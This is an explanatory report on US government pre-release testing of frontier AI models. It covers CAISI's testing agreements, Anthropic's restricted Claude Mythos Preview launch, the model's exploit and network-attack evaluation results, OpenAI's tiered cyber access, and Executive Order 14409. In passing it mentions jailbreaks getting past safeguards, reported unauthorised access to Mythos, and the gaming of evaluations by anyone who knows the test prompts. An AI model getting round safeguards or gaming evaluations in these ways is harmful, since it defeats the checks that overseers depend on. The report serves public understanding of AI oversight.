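# Government Review of Frontier AI Models Before Release: Why Labs Negotiate and How It Changes Their Launches

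## How a model is released, and where a government can intervene

In a pre-release review, a government body tests a new AI model before its developer releases it. These reviews cover frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments test them mainly because these models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws and might help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

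In the United States, this testing began in 2024 under voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic, a leading developer, to withdraw two models three days after their launch. OpenAI then released its next model only to customers whom officials had approved. Congress had passed no law requiring developers to seek government approval. Developers' reasons for seeking it anyway, and its effect on a launch, depend on how a model gets from the computers that trained it to the public and how much of that process can be reversed at each stage.

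### From the end of training to general release

Training produces a set of files containing the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a request. Anyone with these files and enough suitable computers can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it.

At first only a team inside the company can use the new model. The team usually trains it further, so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests, and builds safeguards, including classifiers that screen requests and answers. At this point the company can still retrain the model, postpone its release or delete it without taking a service away from any customer.

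The company then gives more of its staff access to the model, often while work on the safeguards continues. Engineers use it to write code and run experiments, and they may let it work as an agent, carrying out a long task without step-by-step instructions and using tools such as a web browser. An agent with an internet connection can reach other people's systems before the public has heard of the model. The company can cut off its staff's access at once, but it cannot undo what an agent has already done to those systems.

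Next, outside testers examine the model. They include government institutes, private evaluation firms, and specialists whom the developer hires to attack the model, and they normally work under confidentiality terms. Developers frequently give government testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Testers who see only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or the safeguards are blocking it, and safeguards sometimes fail to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what they should block. If the tests reveal a problem, the developer can still repair the safeguards or hold the model back, though this delays the release. This is the easiest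 time for a government to object because no business depends on the model yet.

Some developers then give trusted partners access to a model before its general release. Banks, utilities and software makers are typical candidates, because they can use a flaw-finding model to repair their own systems before attackers have a similar tool. The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, gives the government up to thirty days with a model before trusted partners get it. A partner-only launch stops at this stage, while a staged release then widens access in steps. The developer knows who each partner is, can ask what it did with the model and can end its access individually, though the partner keeps whatever it has learned.

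General release makes the model available to any customer who signs up, through a chat application or through a programming interface on which other companies build products. The developer can still tighten the classifiers, close accounts, block a region or turn the whole model off. But the number of people looking for a jailbreak has grown from dozens to perhaps millions, and customers have begun to depend on the service, so each of these measures now causes problems for some of them.

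### What switching a model off undoes

A developer can withdraw a model of this kind within hours because customers never have a copy of it. They send requests to computers run by the developer, or by a cloud company under contract, and those computers send back the answers. To withdraw the model, the developer stops answering requests or sends them to an older model, neither of which requires users' cooperation.

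The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files, and each downloaded copy then runs on its owner's machine without any contact with the developer. Deleting the original download page leaves those copies working. The classifiers that a developer runs on its own servers are not included in the files, and an owner with some skill can retrain a copy to refuse less. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in this form on 16 June 2026, and the US government's testing centre assessed it afterwards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Such an assessment can warn people about a model but cannot lead to a recall. A government that wants to keep an open-weight model out of circulation therefore has to act before publication, and it may have no means of doing so if the developer is foreign.

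Even when a model runs on the developer's own computers, withdrawing it stops only future use. An intruder who used the model to break into a hospital's network is still in the network. Someone who found a software flaw with the model's help can exploit it until the software's maker issues a fix and users install it. Withdrawal can slow that fix, because defenders lose the model too. A thief who has copied the weights can use the model as if it were open-weight, whatever the developer does with its own servers. Withdrawing a model in the first days after launch therefore prevents more harm than withdrawing it several months later, when attackers have had time to get what they wanted.

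### Testing, approval and recall

Governments have three ways of intervening in this sequence, and what separates them most clearly is what happens if the officials do nothing.

Under testing by agreement, the developer chooses to submit the model, officials report what they find, and the model is released unless the company decides otherwise. Under required approval, the developer may not release the model until the government consents. With a recall, the model is already in use and stays in use until the government acts, by an order or by pressure, so officials have to make their case quickly and against the interests of existing customers. Similarly, American drug makers need approval before they sell a new medicine, while car makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can order a recall later.

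Real proposals do not always fit neatly into one of these. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that requires a government evaluation before release but does not let the evaluator block the model, and the developer can go ahead once a deadline has passed. The institute comments that such a gate binds only in proportion to the evaluator's capacity. If the agency had too few staff to finish on time, the developer could release the model without a completed evaluation, even though the law required one.

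The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that voluntary testing leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria for coverage are narrow or if the review is too short to find the problem. It also suggests that Congress consider the voluntary order alongside the administration's other approach, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model. A government that can recall a model may not need a formal power of approval, because a company that fears losing a model after launch has a reason to seek consent beforehand.

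Such an arrangement, in which a developer needs consent or acts as if it did, is a permission regime. Whether the United States now has one is disputed. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Both could be accurate, because a cautious company may seek consent even when the law doesn't require it.

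### The government bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the US government. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its primary role was much the same. In the autumn of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that order in *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The centre's mission still consists largely of voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations.

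The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, is responsible for classified assessment. Under the executive order, its director decides which models are covered frontier models, those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director also helps set that threshold, with no outside party to catch errors.

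The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The order gives ONCD's head, Sean Cairncross, a consulting role and no formal veto over a model, but he has become one of the main officials in decisions about testing.

The Commerce Department also administers export controls, which may require a company to get a licence before supplying certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. These controls do give the government power to compel companies, and the department used them against Anthropic in June 2026. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved, although it is part of the same department and seems to have tested the model days earlier. The American officials who know most about a model's abilities therefore do not decide whether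 it stays available.

Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests American models and lacks direct regulatory powers. UK AISI is much larger, with almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts the funding ratio at eight to one, apparently because it counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year, whereas Transformer adds half of a two-year loan. Transformer also observes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models credit UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings and may find things that companies cannot publish.

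### The testing agreements, 2024 to May 2026

The first agreements date from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, study their capabilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with the British institute. NIST later reported that the two institutes had jointly evaluated a model before its deployment. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. They also did not provide for any public account of the tests, a gap that the Congressional Research Service singles out.

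On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had already renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that all five major American labs now took part, a count that leaves out Meta. The new terms allowed testing in classified environments. They also let evaluators from other agencies take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security.

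NIST said that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That total shows that testing was routine well before the June confrontations. It is weaker evidence that the tests influenced developers, because NIST did not say how many took place before release or how often a developer changed a model or a release date as a result.

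None of these agreements gave CAISI the power to stop a release. The May 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. But a developer does give up exclusive knowledge of its model. Once officials from several agencies have seen what the model can do without safeguards, the findings can reach people who hold powers that CAISI lacks.

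CAISI's position weakened soon after the May announcement. According to unnamed people in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story of June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down, and officials including Cairncross told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The halt seems not to have covered every assessment, because the centre's website later listed its assessment of Z.ai's model. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported in August that the head of NIST had taken over as acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer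 to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. CNA was relaying a report in The Information that rests on an unnamed White House official. The centre still had no permanent head in November, when two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House.

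## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a partner-only launch the developer chose

On 7 April 2026, two months before the executive order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public. It gave the model to about fifty organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of this programme, mentions discussions with US officials about the model but no request to hold it back. A footnote in the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on the model, states that the decision to withhold it from the public did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its precautions against catastrophic risks.

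OpenAI had tried something similar seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full model, for example to produce fake news. It released larger versions in steps, and the full model that November. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz names GPT-2 as the only earlier model that its developer initially withheld from the public. He considers the fear reasonable for its time, although GPT-2 proved harmless. Unlike OpenAI, which published GPT-2's weights at each step, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's weights and could still withdraw the model.

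### What the partners received

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Together they maintain most of the main operating systems and browsers and run much of the world's cloud computing. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

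Anthropic's terms limited all partners to cybersecurity work. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, a partner would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it returned. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

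Anthropic used classifiers to monitor this work for misuse, but not to block any of it. To learn how serious a flaw is, a defender often has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and a classifier cannot easily tell that request from an attacker's. Anthropic planned to block many or most such requests in a general release. A partner-only launch therefore relies on knowing who the user is rather than screening requests, and it gives partners a more useful tool than the public would get.

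Vetting can also fail. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*, an article on a minor news site, mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. If the report is right, someone gained access to the model without passing Anthropic's checks, and the classifiers would not have blocked them from trying to use it in an attack.

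### The head-start argument

Anthropic's stated reason was to give defenders a "head start" over attackers, as Anthropic puts it on the programme's web page.

Its security researchers gave the fullest version of the argument in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They compare the new models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as security experts had feared, but today they are mainly a tool for developers who want to find flaws first. The researchers expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, but warn that until then attackers could benefit more if developers release models carelessly. A restricted launch would let defenders start with the most important systems while few others had comparable models.

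How much this is worth depends on how far Mythos Preview exceeded the tools attackers already had, how soon rivals would catch up, and whether defenders could repair flaws as fast as the model found them.

### Evidence of what the model could do

Anthropic was most worried about exploits. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely turned them into working attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the improvement in this ability as one of the main motives for the restricted launch.

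The clearest comparison with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, uses the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had found a set of crashes in version 147, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed in version 148. The testers sorted the crashes into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each, 250 in all, to turn a crash into a program that could read a secret file and copy it elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues count 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview, compared with two from Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts.

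The test was easier than attacking a real user because the testers had removed the browser's sandbox, which normally stops a hijacked page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

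Anthropic also had the model search for unreported flaws. The model found thousands that it rated as serious, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Outsiders could check very little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It instead published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will later prove which findings it held at the time. Contractors hired by Anthropic, rather than independent reviewers, checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

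*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes UK AISI's independent test of the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and each step depends on earlier ones across several machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

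The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even one success shows that the model can do it. The simulated network was less protected than many real ones because no staff or software defended it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

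These results support Anthropic's claim of a large improvement over its earlier models. They give less support to the more alarming idea that anyone with the model could break into almost anything.

### How long the head start lasted, and what defenders did with it

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. In UK AISI's tests, it completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April result. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, so Anthropic was probably still ahead. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic still expected many other developers to have models of this class in six to twelve months.

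The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses many requests for help with attacks, so defenders kept some of their advantage for as long as OpenAI's safeguards worked, even after the gap between the two companies' models narrowed.

Flaws took longer to repair than to find. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla alone had repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence from outside Anthropic that the model helped. Open-source maintainers had repaired only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

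Part of that gap exists because many reports were recent, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thinks it missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. More time with the model would not help them much unless they also had more people to write and check repairs.

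### Computing capacity, price and publicity

Some observers doubted that safety was the only reason for the restricted launch. They most commonly suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Lee's opinion column *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026) describes this suspicion and Anthropic's reply that its motive was purely safety.

The best evidence for the capacity explanation came from Anthropic. In March, Fortune (2026) revealed the model's existence after a data leak that included a draft announcement. The Information quotes the draft as calling Mythos "very expensive" to serve and saying that the company would have to make it much more efficient before any general release. An April Fortune article (2026) adds that Anthropic was suffering outages and had capped use at peak hours. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute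 Limits and AI Safety Concerns* says OpenAI reportedly told investors that Anthropic was short of computing power, but OpenAI, as a competitor, had an obvious interest in that explanation.

"Purely" is hard to accept, because Anthropic's leaked draft named cost as an obstacle to general release. But a shortage of computing power does not explain why Anthropic allowed only security work and gave away a large amount of use. It could have sold its limited capacity to the highest bidders for any kind of work. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* shows that the draft also included the security concern, in a warning about models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Both motives were probably real, and Anthropic did not have to choose between them while both supported the same decision.

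There is less evidence about price. Partners were due to pay once their free use ran out, so the programme might have become a good business with large customers. But no published figures show what it earned, and the same draft warned that the model would be very expensive for customers.

The restricted launch did bring Anthropic publicity. Lee writes that the news "reverberated across businesses and governments", and Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing about two months later, but that timing does not show that it withheld the model to attract investors. According to AI Directory, citing the Financial Times, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that Anthropic might not have had the computing power to share Mythos more widely, but that the danger from AI-assisted hacking was real. AI Directory also notes that Anthropic had not fully shared the test results behind its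 warning. UK AISI's evaluation partly addresses that criticism and makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger.

### OpenAI's wider scheme

OpenAI chose a different way to give defenders an advantage. It first released GPT-5.5 to the public, then on 7 May began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Defenders who pass an identity check can use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses least and comes with closer monitoring.

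OpenAI illustrates the levels with a request to write an exploit for a known flaw in a popular web programming tool. The ordinary version declines and offers a safer check. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit so that they can test a repair on their own machines, but will not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live website, for penetration testers who have the owner's permission.

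CyberScoop calls GPT-5.5-Cyber the highest-capability tier of Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme, which uses the same three levels. OpenAI says it trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it significantly more skilled. An unnamed source told Axios that the model was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). If OpenAI and the source are both right, the public already had a model close to Mythos in ability, but with safeguards.

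Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos. OpenAI, by contrast, was willing to rely on its own safeguards and reserve only the most permissive version of its model for partners. That made the model useful to far more people, but also gave many more the chance to try to break its safeguards.

Anthropic later moved closer to this approach. Security professionals apply through its Cyber Verification Program for models with fewer restrictions, and in October 2026 it expanded the program to three levels of access. The Glasswing partners were to move into one of those levels.

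### Smaller defenders

Critics could object that partner-only launches help companies that already have the largest security teams, since Amazon, Apple and Google head the partner list. A regional hospital or a small software firm faces many of the same attackers but gets no access, and may end up competing with firms that have it.

Anthropic's answer is that when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software benefits. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and let maintainers apply for access. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many from sectors that the first group had barely covered, such as water, power and healthcare. Others could use Claude Security, a product that searches code with Anthropic's publicly available models, and qualifying security teams could ask for the tools that the partners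 had developed. OpenAI responds through its access scheme. Any defender can apply for the middle level, which the company recommends for most defensive work, and it expects to widen access as its checks improve.

The argument that repairs spread is sound for software that updates itself, as most browsers do, but weaker for a hospital that takes months to install an update. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Mythos wrote an exploit for an already disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Faster repair by large firms could therefore leave slow updaters more exposed once attackers have similar models.

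Anthropic accepts that the programme was too small for the problem. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but the programme had about 200 partners even after it expanded in June. A partner-only launch can protect widely used software without reaching most of the people who have to defend networks.

### How Washington became involved

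Anthropic had itself brought the model to the government's attention. By launch day it was already discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials, and it offered to help federal, state and local authorities assess the risks. Ten days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Model* (bayesiansapien, 2026), a personal notes page and so a weak source. The page describes the meeting as an attempt to end a months-long dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, with the government's interest in Mythos providing the opportunity.

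OpenAI's model made it harder to treat the matter as one company's decision. Axios reported that by 7 May White House officials were urgently debating how to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. Around the same time, The Decoder wrote that officials were considering whether to regulate such releases. When Anthropic added its 150 partners on 2 June, it said it had first worked closely with the US government for several weeks, but it did not say whether officials had chosen or rejected any partners.

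Executive Order 14409 followed that month. Its voluntary review selects models based on their cyber capabilities, the same kind of capabilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from general release.

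## Executive Order 14409: a voluntary review of up to thirty days

### The draft of May and the order of June

President Trump was due to sign the order in the Oval Office on 21 May 2026, with AI executives present. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's Lawfare article *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the unsigned draft in full. The draft would have created a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days before trusted partners got them. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), which doesn't name them.

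Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Other explanations rest mostly on unnamed sources. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly called him the night before or that morning to warn that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also objected, while OpenAI supported the draft. Gizmodo mentions a simpler possible explanation, that the leading chief executives could not attend.

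Two unnamed officials described the order's revival in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked on it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross of ONCD. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration it could not put off a policy forever while models grew more powerful. Trump approved a revised text on the night of 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

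BGR found that the final order made two notable changes to the draft. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. The draft already contained the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing. Industry pressure therefore shortened the review but did not change who would run it or how.

### What section 3 sets up

Most of the order concerns the government's own computer systems and help for other defenders. Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, 60 days to design a test and a framework for cooperation with developers. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) puts the deadline at 1 August. Officials finished the framework in August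 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The classified benchmarking process measures only cyber capabilities, and the agencies set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The NSA director then decides on particular models, after consulting Cairncross, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, because the criteria are classified. Another Lawfare article, Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), accepts that the test material has to stay secret, since anyone who knew the prompts and scoring rules could game the result. Tillipman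 objects to keeping the standard itself secret, because outsiders then have no meaningful way to challenge a decision.

A developer may ask for this decision while a model is still in development. But, as Tillipman points out, the order does not require the director to wait for a request. The NSA could label a company's model as covered even if the company stayed out of the framework. This matters mainly after launch, because the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model that the developer had not shared.

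If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order calls for protections against leaks, theft and misuse of the company's intellectual property, but leaves the details to the framework. It does not require officials to reach or publish a conclusion by the end of the period, and section 3 gives them no power to fail a model.

The developer and the government also work together to choose the trusted partners that will get early access. The law firm A&O Shearman observes that the order gives no criteria for this choice. Being chosen is commercially valuable because partners get a head start on their competitors as well as on attackers. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary process but feared that the government could "weaponize" its discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien,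 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, Associated Press). In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House denies that the administration picks winners and losers.

Section 2, a separate provision, directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could help some of the smaller defenders that Anthropic's programme had barely reached, but the section does not provide the staff to use the tools.

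### What the thirty days mean for a launch

Under the text printed in the Federal Register, the government gets access before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports, including those by O'Brien and WIRED, say this happens before public release instead. The two versions give the same date only if the developer releases the model straight to the public, and they can differ by weeks if partners get it first.

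Suppose a developer has a covered model ready on 1 September and wants partners to use it for four weeks before general release. Under the order, government review comes before partner access, so if the review takes the full 30 days, partners get the model on 1 October and the public gets it on 29 October. In the version reported in the press, the 30 days only have to precede public release, so partners could start on 1 September, alongside the government, and general release could follow on 1 October.

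The difference would have been even greater for Claude Mythos Preview, whose launch prompted the order. Anthropic gave the model to partners on 7 April with no date for general release. If the order had been in force and the government had taken the full thirty days, officials would have had the model from about 8 March. The order's wording suits a partner-only launch like this one, while the press version would have left officials with no release date to count back from.

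The order suits other launches less well. If a developer plans no partner stage, there is no partner release date from which to count back the government's 30 days, although the natural reading is that they would come before the first outside release. The order also doesn't define "trusted partner", so it is unclear whether a developer has to withhold a model from private evaluators or UK AISI during the government's period, or whether testing by them counts as something other than release.

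The review can last at most 30 days, and a developer can avoid some or all of that delay by giving officials access while its own staff are still testing the model and building safeguards, but officials may then examine a version that differs from the one released. The order sets no deadline for the NSA director to decide whether a model is covered, or for the government and the developer to agree on partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A cautious company would allow more time because the steps without deadlines could also delay a release.

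The shorter period also reduces the government's workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the 90-day draft, doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model in the queue. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had counted six releases in a recent three-month span. If all six had been reviewed for the maximum time, officials would have had about six models under review at once with a 90-day limit and about two with a 30-day limit. However, the shorter limit gives officials a third of the time to examine each model, so they will miss a flaw that takes two months to find.

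### What an executive order can require

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for Congress, explains that an order can bind a private company only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the necessary power. In 1952 President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because he had no such power. In April 2020, when President Trump ordered action to keep meat plants operating, he could cite the Defense Production Act, which lets a president give priority to contracts needed for national defence.

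Executive Order 14409 cites no such statute as its basis, only the Constitution and laws of the United States in general. Section 3 gives instructions only to officials. A developer that ignored the framework would not violate the order or face a penalty under it.

The disclaimer in section 3(c) gives officials no new power to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new models. It does not stop them from using powers they already have, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the nearly identical draft as "explicitly barred" from becoming a licensing regime, which is a stronger claim than the wording supports.

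The distinction mattered ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. The actions are hard to reconcile with the order's cooperative tone, but they do not breach section 3(c), because the department relied on a different law.

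The order gives developers little protection either. Under Section 5(c), it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or the NSA director mistakenly labelled it as covered, the developer could not sue under the order. Richards notes that courts can review what agencies do to carry out an executive order, so the developer might still have a claim under another law. A later president can also revoke the order without Congress's approval.

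### Whether the review is voluntary

The administration's legal argument is strong because companies have no duty to take part and the order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. On the day of the signing, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and called such oversight overreach that would have "chilling effects" on speech and innovation. The major developers had also agreed to government testing before the order was signed.

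The companies' public reactions weakly support this account. Anthropic and Google welcomed the order, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "gets the balance right", according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. But a company afraid of the government would probably have praised it too. OpenAI's request the same day for stricter rules, including mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, is better evidence. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests a commercial motive as well, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper rivals.

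Tillipman argues that companies may comply because the government is also their customer. An agency buying AI services could score suppliers higher if their models have been through the review, and later make the review a condition of the contract. Federal contractors that build products on a model could then demand the same of its developer, even if the developer sells nothing to the government. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, developed this way. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and was eventually written into law.

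Tillipman's examples come from other programmes, so this is a forecast of what agencies could do with the new framework. But developers had recently seen how damaging a dispute with the government could be. After a disagreement over a Pentagon contract, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using its technology. A court had temporarily blocked both measures by the time Tillipman wrote in June.

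Officials can also apply pressure without a contract by asking a company to delay or limit a launch. If the company thinks refusing would hurt it, the request has much the same effect as a licensing decision. But it lacks the procedure that normally comes with a licence, such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. A company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to challenge, and its competitors cannot tell whether officials treated all the companies equally.

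Frazier and Rozenshtein worry about this kind of government, but they treat that worry as a reason to support the order. They wrote after Trump had shelved the draft, and thought its drawbacks were acceptable. Without a settled process, they argue, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". They also expected that a government without a process would overreact to a serious AI-enabled cyberattack.

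The signed order addresses part of their concern by identifying the officials who decide and stating how long the government's access should last. But a developer cannot enforce that time limit, and officials can still make requests outside the framework.

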